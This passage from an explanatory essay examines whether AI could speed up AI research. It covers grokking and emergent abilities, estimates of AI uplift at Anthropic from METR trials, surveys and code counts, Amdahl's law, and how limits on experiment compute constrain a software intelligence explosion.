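*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a different lesson from the same event. The pile stood in the middle of a city with no containment building, and Fermi's advance understanding of the reaction prevented a disaster. Even good physicists missed things. The 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test had three times the expected yield because its designers thought that one ingredient, lithium-7, was inert. The supplement argues that people understand AI far less well than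 Fermi understood his pile. I find this use of the story more convincing. It is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know where the threshold lies, including those who claim it is near.

### Abrupt changes inside training

Phase transitions also come up in AI because neural networks sometimes learn suddenly. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, learns the rule behind them. The standard task is modular arithmetic, which is like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A small network may get every training example right within hundreds of training steps but need thousands before it can answer questions it has not seen.

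*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that researchers can watch parts of the eventual solution form inside the network before its test score moves, so the underlying change is more gradual than the jump in the score. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the network during the long wait before the jump to water heated past its boiling point that has not yet boiled. In this account, random variation in training eventually moves the network out of that state, so training settings that add more randomness should shorten the wait. The account comes from a simplified model that can be solved exactly.

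A steep curve does not prove a phase transition in the physicist's sense. A true transition gets sharper as the system gets larger, whereas an ordinary steep change stays rounded. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a small network learning addition on clocks of different sizes. Bi and colleagues trained the same network on varying fractions of each clock's addition table, with 50 random starts per setting, and measured how strongly its internal activity had condensed into a few patterns. On larger clocks, the change became sharper and stayed near the same place, at roughly 40% of the table. The variation between runs also kept growing with clock size instead of levelling off, which counts strongly against a smooth change. They could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

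A related debate is about "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues described many such cases in 2022, including multi-step reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the choice of metric. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The graph of scores looks like a take-off even though the underlying skill has improved steadily.

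This objection explains many apparent jumps, but later work suggests it does not explain them all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls to a tipping point, which remains visible under continuous metrics.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation of sudden jumps that partly supports both sides. They trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points for each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that could not. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, so they were not produced by a discontinuous one. But the share of successful models rose mostly gradually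 with size. Researchers usually train only one model per size, so they see a sudden jump when one model falls in the lower cluster and the next larger one falls in the upper cluster.

They found a similar pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They reset its final layers in 80 random ways and retrained each version on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions failed even to answer in the right format. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% all of them succeeded.

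In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model. The ability to continue a repeated sequence, one of the skills they tested, appeared abruptly and at a different point in each run. In some of the smaller models it never appeared. The skill emerged at the same time as new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could largely do the task too. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

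So some jumps in single skills are real. We can still infer little from them about the pace of research, because none of the networks in these experiments uses a newly learned skill, such as clock arithmetic, to build a better network.

Research also draws on many skills. If AI gains each one suddenly but at a random time, its total ability can still rise smoothly, just as a city's population can grow smoothly although each birth is abrupt. The exception would be a skill whose absence holds back all the others. Yudkowsky expected AI theory to be such a skill, and thought AI's growth would change abruptly once AI could do it. Even then, the sudden rise in research labour would start a lasting acceleration only if k were above 1.

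### Looking for early-warning signs

Physical systems often show signs of an approaching transition. One common sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to settle after a small disturbance the closer it is to its critical point. Fermi saw this in the pile. When one of the control strips was one centimetre from the critical position, the neutron count took about four hours to respond, compared with about two minutes when the strip was fully out.

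Researchers have found warning signs for grokking, at least in small networks. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained a network on one batch of examples and then another, repeated this in the opposite order, and measured how much the results differed. The two tasks were turning simple commands into actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. In all 26 runs where Xu could detect both a sharp rise in this difference and the network learning the rule, the rise came first. When training was slow, the rise came within the first tenth of the wait for the network to learn the rule.

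The signal is less useful than it sounds. The networks had at most about 1.5 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that in modular arithmetic, neither this signal nor the related ones predicted which tasks the network would grok and which it never would, so they cannot be used to distinguish an approaching transition from a false alarm.

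Xu's signal also concerns a single training run, so it cannot show that the pace of AI research is near a threshold. The growth equation does imply something like critical slowing down for research as a whole. If AI does all the work and λ is slightly below β, a burst of extra progress fades very slowly, and the growth rate halves only after 1/(β − λ) doublings of algorithmic efficiency. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.7 and a first doubling of six months, that takes ten doublings, or about seven years. A company could look for unusually slow fading, but it would have to hold its computing power and staff fixed long enough to see it. AI companies have been adding to both every year, which would hide the slow fading.

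## How much research labour AI adds

In the first step of the feedback loop, better models add research labour. During 2026, estimates of AI's uplift at a single company, Anthropic, ranged from about 1.5 to about 12. The range is wide partly because the models improved over the year and partly because the estimates measured different things.

### Speed, copies and quality

AI adds labour most visibly by working fast. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the obscure one responsible in about two hours. Such work normally takes two or three days.

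A company can also run many copies of a model at once. According to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), leading companies had only a few hundred people working on AI software, and automating their jobs could quickly raise that number to the equivalent of millions.

Making researchers faster adds more than hiring proportionally more of them, because people in a larger team get in each other's way. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.6, a company would need about 46 times as many ordinary researchers to match a team that does everything ten times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Most estimates for AI companies are meant to measure this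 kind of speedup.

AI can also improve the quality of research decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Favaro and Clark report that in another 127 moments, when the human's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

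Finally, AI can take over a whole task. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing as well as the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

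### Why the last tasks matter most

People still do part of most research projects, and that part limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours and AI now does half of the work instantly. The other 50 hours remain, so the project goes at most twice as fast. If AI does a share f of the work, the limit is

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating 50% of the work would speed up the project by a factor of 2, automating 90% by 10, and automating 99% by 100. The real speed-up is lower because AI takes time too, and people have to tell it what to do and check the results. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as a person, the project speeds up by a factor of only 5.3.

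Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic has already run into it. Once Claude was producing much more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

Under the formula, steady gains in automation can also produce a sharp rise in speed near the end. Suppose AI takes over another 10% of the original work every year. The speed-up reaches 2x after five years, 5x after eight and 10x after nine. The ninth year's gain, from 80% to 90%, halves the work left for people, whereas the first year's gain, from 0% to 10%, reduces it by only a tenth.

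But whether the rise comes late depends on what "steady" means. If the human share of the work halved every year, the speed-up would double every year, with no extra surge at the end. Nobody has measured which pattern AI research follows, because f is a share of the time the work took before AI, and companies do not publish those figures.

Improving models does not raise f proportionally either. METR (2026) points out that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each fix will take longer.

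Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If coding takes almost no time, they can write more code and do less of something else. For example, a researcher might test five ideas instead of spending a day working out which is best. This substitution can push the speed-up above 1/(1−f).

### How sudden the handover could be

Forethought treats how long the handover from people to AI takes as a separate question from how much faster progress is at the end. The handover starts when 1% more AI labour would raise the pace of progress a tenth as much as 1% more human labour would, and it ends when that ratio reaches nine-tenths. Forethought admits that these cut-offs are arbitrary, but with any similar choice, the handover could take anywhere from months to decades, and the pace could rise twofold or a hundredfold along the way.

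Forethought thinks the handover is unlikely to happen suddenly, partly because each loop has built-in delays, such as the roughly three months needed to train a leading model. AI will also take over tasks gradually, especially if they are varied, take a long time or leave few records to learn from. Both factors are likely to slow software less than chip design or manufacturing, because software work is entirely virtual, there is plenty of data about it online, and the people who know how to do it already work for AI companies. Estimates of the initial speed-up from automating software research range from 2-fold to 20-fold, though Forethought calls them very speculative.

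Paul Christiano's argument for a continuous take-off suggests that years of partial automation would spread the acceleration out. Suppose full automation would make research 20 times as fast as it was before AI. A company that went straight from human research to full automation would get that whole speed-up at once. If partial automation had already made its research five times as fast, full automation would only multiply the pace by four. The company would also have used up many of the easiest ideas by then.

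However, partial automation spreads the acceleration out only if it speeds up research substantially, and automating the first half of the work at most doubles the pace. Most of the acceleration could still come late, after years of AI doing much of the work but speeding up research only modestly.

It therefore matters whether AI masters the last tasks together or one at a time. People will keep some of them for years if each needs a different ability. But if they all depend on one ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running, AI could take them over quickly once it has that ability. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding in about fifteen months. But Forethought would expect AI to take over coding quickly, because coding has abundant examples and quick tests of whether the result works, and research judgment has neither. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple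 model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to predict that AI would reach 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

### Experiments with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people similar tasks, allow AI on only some of the tasks, and time the work. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

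That result is now out of date, because the AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of a year later. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because many later estimates depend on people's beliefs about their own productivity.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to reduce the time tasks took, by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, although both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

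METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and did something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

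Neither experiment took place inside an AI company. The developers were maintaining existing software, whereas AI researchers spend much of their time on other work, such as interpreting results. The experiments therefore give reason to be cautious about self-reports, but they don't provide an estimate of uplift in AI research.

### What eight times as much code implies

The best-known figures for AI companies themselves are that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that code per engineer there has risen eightfold, but neither figure measures uplift.

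The 80% figure counts lines that Anthropic merged into its production code and could attribute to Claude. Favaro and Clark call the figure conservative, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But AI can write most of a company's code without having taken over most of the work its engineers used to do. With total output up eightfold, even the remaining fifth could be 1.6 times as much code as a typical engineer used to merge.

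Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what it does imply. In the simplest version of the calculation, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, weighted by the share of time that each took before AI. If coding took a share c of the time, code output has risen by a factor M and nothing else has changed, then

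$$\text{uplift} = M^{c}$$

With c at one half and M at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This version assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and 1 in the simple version above. Kwa tried a range of values and found that the choice made surprisingly little difference.

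| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift time to other work as coding gets faster. Their code output can then rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster, which frees up a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up explains the extra code. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²).

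When the elasticity is 0, 1/(1−f) is a strict limit. If coding is half of the work, even instant coding could then only double researchers' code output, because twice as much code would require twice as much of the other work, which would take up all their time. An eightfold rise in code output rules out an elasticity of 0, as long as researchers write code only when it is useful.

That condition may not hold. Kwa names several ways in which the extra code could be worth less than it seems:

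- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If the same is true at Anthropic, with a factor of about 1.8, Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of around 2.
- Researchers may be writing code that they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for the sake of one check.
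- Writing code with AI may simply be more fun, so people do more of it than their research needs.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. By the end of 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters, though the newer models' code was not much wordier. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, after allowing for the other problems and for AI helping less with important code than with routine code. Any help with reading, planning or analysis would add to that.

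Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued for a lower figure. The post's guess was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Kwa's estimate is better supported, since it uses data on how much code people actually produced. But it depends on researchers using their time sensibly, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

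### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them, and their estimates have risen quickly. In a 2025 survey, staff reported that they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. In March 2026, 130 people from its research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average was about 12 times. That figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

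Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than 4. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimated it at only about 1.55, with low confidence, and complained that Anthropic had not made clear what it meant by productivity. An employee who reports a fourfold gain might mean that AI is as useful as being able to do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Or they might mean only that today's tasks would take four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim because many of those tasks would not be worth doing without AI.

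A METR survey shows how much the wording can matter. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the project hardly needs one. Anthropic's March poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that respondents to such surveys count the extra tasks regardless.

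Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the results of the 2025 trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

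According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

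Even accurate personal estimates can overstate how much a whole company speeds up. If everyone writes code four times faster but results still wait for the same few reviewers, the company speeds up by much less than a factor of four. The figure of 12 is not absurd, though. Cotra calculates that AI would need to provide an uplift of roughly 10 to double Anthropic's overall pace, although that result depends heavily on how much of the progress comes from computing power.

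The estimates for spring 2026 probably differ partly because they treat low-value work differently. Kwa's 2.5 and the 1.4 to 2 in METR's survey are both meant to discount it, while the 4 from Anthropic's staff probably includes some of it. Most of this evidence is consistent with an uplift of around 2 for Anthropic's researchers at that time. The uplift had probably risen by October, since Anthropic's models had improved, but an emoji poll cannot show by how much.

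### Benchmarks, contests and job titles

Benchmarks don't rely on people's opinions, and the gains on some research tasks have been large. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Favaro and Clark warn that the result depends on how much the original code can be improved, so it does not mean that real training runs are 52 times as fast.

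A task must have a clear goal and an automatic score to work as a benchmark, and much research has neither. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, and rarely test whether AI can come up with research ideas or choose between them. A high score may also overstate how useful the AI's work is. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, AI tries to fix real bugs, and automated tests check the fixes. In March 2026, METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed.

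Public contests come closer to real research because they record improvements as people and AI systems find them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The best time directly measures algorithmic progress, and each new record builds on earlier ones. In April 2026, METR sorted the contributions by whether people or AI agents had made them, according to its *Notes*. In August, two METR researchers looked for signs of acceleration in wider records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

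Unlike code counts or surveys, a contest like this can show AI systems finding improvements that nobody told them to look for. But it has a single clear goal and very short training runs, so it favours what AI already does well. Many ideas that help a small model also don't help a large one. Agents could therefore dominate the contest while people still did most of the work of choosing what to put into the next large model.

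OpenAI has stated its goals in terms of jobs instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in 2025 that the company was aiming for an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues also report, expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. These goals are hard to convert into an uplift. An intern who needs constant supervision adds little, while a hundred thousand copies of a good one could transform a company if it had enough computing power to run their experiments. A system could also be much better than any intern at programming but worse at noticing that a result makes no sense.

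### Better ways to measure it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. No single one would be enough, but several would be hard to inflate just by producing more code:

- **How researchers spend their time.** If AI is taking over a task, people should be spending less time on it. This comes closest to measuring f directly.
- **Spending on capital and labour.** If AI is replacing researchers, a company should be spending a growing share of its research budget on computing power and a shrinking share on salaries.
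- **The number of researchers.** A company that keeps up its pace with fewer people is probably getting more of its labour from AI.
- **How the company divides its computing power.** This would show, for example, how much goes to running AI researchers and how much to training new models.

Each of these could still change for other reasons. A company might spend more on computing power because chips cost more, or hire fewer people because it is short of money. Time records would also help to interpret the code figures. Kwa notes that if Anthropic's researchers now spend about as much time coding as before AI, the simple version of the calculation is roughly right. If they spend much less, code is a poorer substitute for their other work.

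METR recommends that survey questions be about the value of people's work, and that companies put them to managers or productivity specialists, who may have a more realistic view than the people doing the work. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI for that month, but nobody had to pay. To give such answers real consequences, METR suggests that some participants actually lose access.

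New experiments could avoid some of the problems that spoiled METR's second trial. METR could set the tasks itself, so that developers cannot hold back the ones they most want AI's help with. It could also run shorter and better-paid experiments, or assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. But these options become more expensive as AI improves, because a task that takes an afternoon with AI may take weeks by hand. METR has suggested instead using screen recordings or logs to measure how much time people spend instructing an AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves.

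Most of this information exists only inside AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it private. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report some of it confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. METR saw far more than the public has when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

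## Computing power for experiments as a limit

The second step of the feedback loop turns research labour into better algorithms. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and extra labour does not supply more chips.

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint on progress if AI labour became abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

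Experiments also compete for chips with the AI models that do research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute that could each limit the feedback loop: testing ideas, running these models, and training the next model. A company that moves chips from experiments to AI researchers gets more research labour but can run fewer tests. Outsiders don't know how companies divide their research budgets between these uses, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the biggest unknowns.

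### How well labour can replace compute

How much a shortage of compute matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, the same measure Kwa applied to code and other work. If it is high, a company short of chips can compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully, but if it is low, extra researchers mostly wait for compute to run theirs.

Economists usually describe this with a formula that gives each input a weight. With equal weights, it is

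$$F = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. If compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 10, research effort rises to √10, or about 3.2.

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). With K held at 1, ten times the labour gives 2/(1 + 0.1), or about 1.8 times the effort. Adding more labour shrinks the 0.1 towards zero, so F stays below 2 however many researchers are added.

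| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 limits how far research effort can grow, but the limit rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. At an elasticity of 0.9, research effort could grow up to about 500-fold.

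Studies of labour and capital in the wider economy mostly find elasticities below 1. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these elasticities imply ceilings between 2 and 100. One estimate for American manufacturing, about 0.7, gives a ceiling of roughly 6, and Epoch AI has cited it as a reason to expect a software-only acceleration to end early.

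Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about 2, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, possibly because industries reorganise around whatever is abundant.

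Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for a company with unlimited superhuman researchers, and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, Davidson expects compute to have little effect early in an acceleration and a large effect later. The table partly supports this, since the two ends of the range differ little at 10 times the labour but already differ by a factor of 3 at 1,000 times.

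### What company spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how the elasticity changes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, assuming that AI supplies the labour and compute stays fixed.

- If the elasticity is above 1, the threshold stays where it was, at r = 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula. With equal weights, that means an r above 2.
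- If it is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort. Growth can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

They then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data has 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company should buy more compute per researcher, and the size of that response gives an estimate of the elasticity.

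Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute in raw operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training runs, the elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

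The disagreement comes from how the price of compute is measured. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can easily switch to the cheaper input. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured per experiment, companies were spending a growing share of their money on an input that was becoming more expensive, which happens when buyers cannot manage without it.

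Neither estimate is reliable. The raw-compute version rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The near-frontier version depends heavily on the assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Whitfill and Wu took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data cannot show how companies cope when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong".

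The raw-compute estimate also varies more than the paper's description of the results suggests. It stayed between about 1.5 and 2.8 in most checks, but fell to 0.89 when the price of compute was calculated differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights the ceiling would be about 325 times the original effort, too high to matter for a long time.

### The case for experiments

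More statistics of this kind may not help much, because the history of AI companies contains little evidence about what happens when labour grows rapidly and compute stays fixed. After the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, for example, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose ways to test how much compute limits algorithmic progress. A company or funder could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improves an algorithm. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, compute would be less of a bottleneck than sceptics think. Another experiment would test how many algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

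Ho and Whitfill don't expect this to settle the debate. Testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much. Randomly assigned budgets would also have to be very unequal to imitate a world with thousands of AI researchers for every human researcher.

The result could still raise the threshold substantially. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes up about two-thirds of an AI company's research budget. In a competitive market with an elasticity of 1, an input's weight in the formula equals its share of spending, so labour's weight would be one-third and r would have to exceed 3. None of their central estimates of r is that high, although several are above the simpler threshold of 1.

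### Ways to need less compute

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe several ways in which AI researchers could get more out of the same chips:

- **Smaller experiments.** OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might learn to skip most large tests.
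- **Better experiments.** With plenty of labour, a company could look for bugs before each run, compare every result with all the earlier ones, and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear.
- **Research that needs little compute.** Better prompts, fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and the software around a model can all improve what it does without a large training run.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The chips can also supply twice as much AI labour, if labour rises in proportion to A. When both inputs to the formula double, research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity. The threshold then returns to r = 1, and the compute bottleneck no longer affects the long-run condition.

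Better algorithms ease this limit only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain useful. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the newest ones, better algorithms do not help, because companies use the savings to train more capable models and the tests have to grow too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. He argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if those experiments were essential. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but the number of researchers also grew quickly, which may have hidden part of the effect.

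Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power would still slow progress. In the past, each increase in computing power gave researchers new easy ideas to find, and this source of ideas would end if computing power stopped growing. They therefore lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

Even people who expect an intelligence explosion assume that limited compute will cancel much of the benefit of extra labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the initial speed-up from fully automating AI research at between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, an 8-fold speed-up with fixed compute would take 64 times the labour. In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold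 in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can stand in for large ones only if algorithms behave similarly at both scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They found that the most valuable algorithms behaved differently at small and large scales.

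Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same standard. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

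They then trained models of increasing size and compared the transformer, the network design that underlies today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy standard and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

Correcting the balance between model size and training data multiplied the gains by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the transformer account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Those gains total 3,360-fold, and the earlier estimate was about 6.5 times larger.

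The data correction also shows how small experiments can mislead researchers about large models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Their recipe was close to the best at the sizes they had tested, but it got further from the best as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better recipe in 2022.

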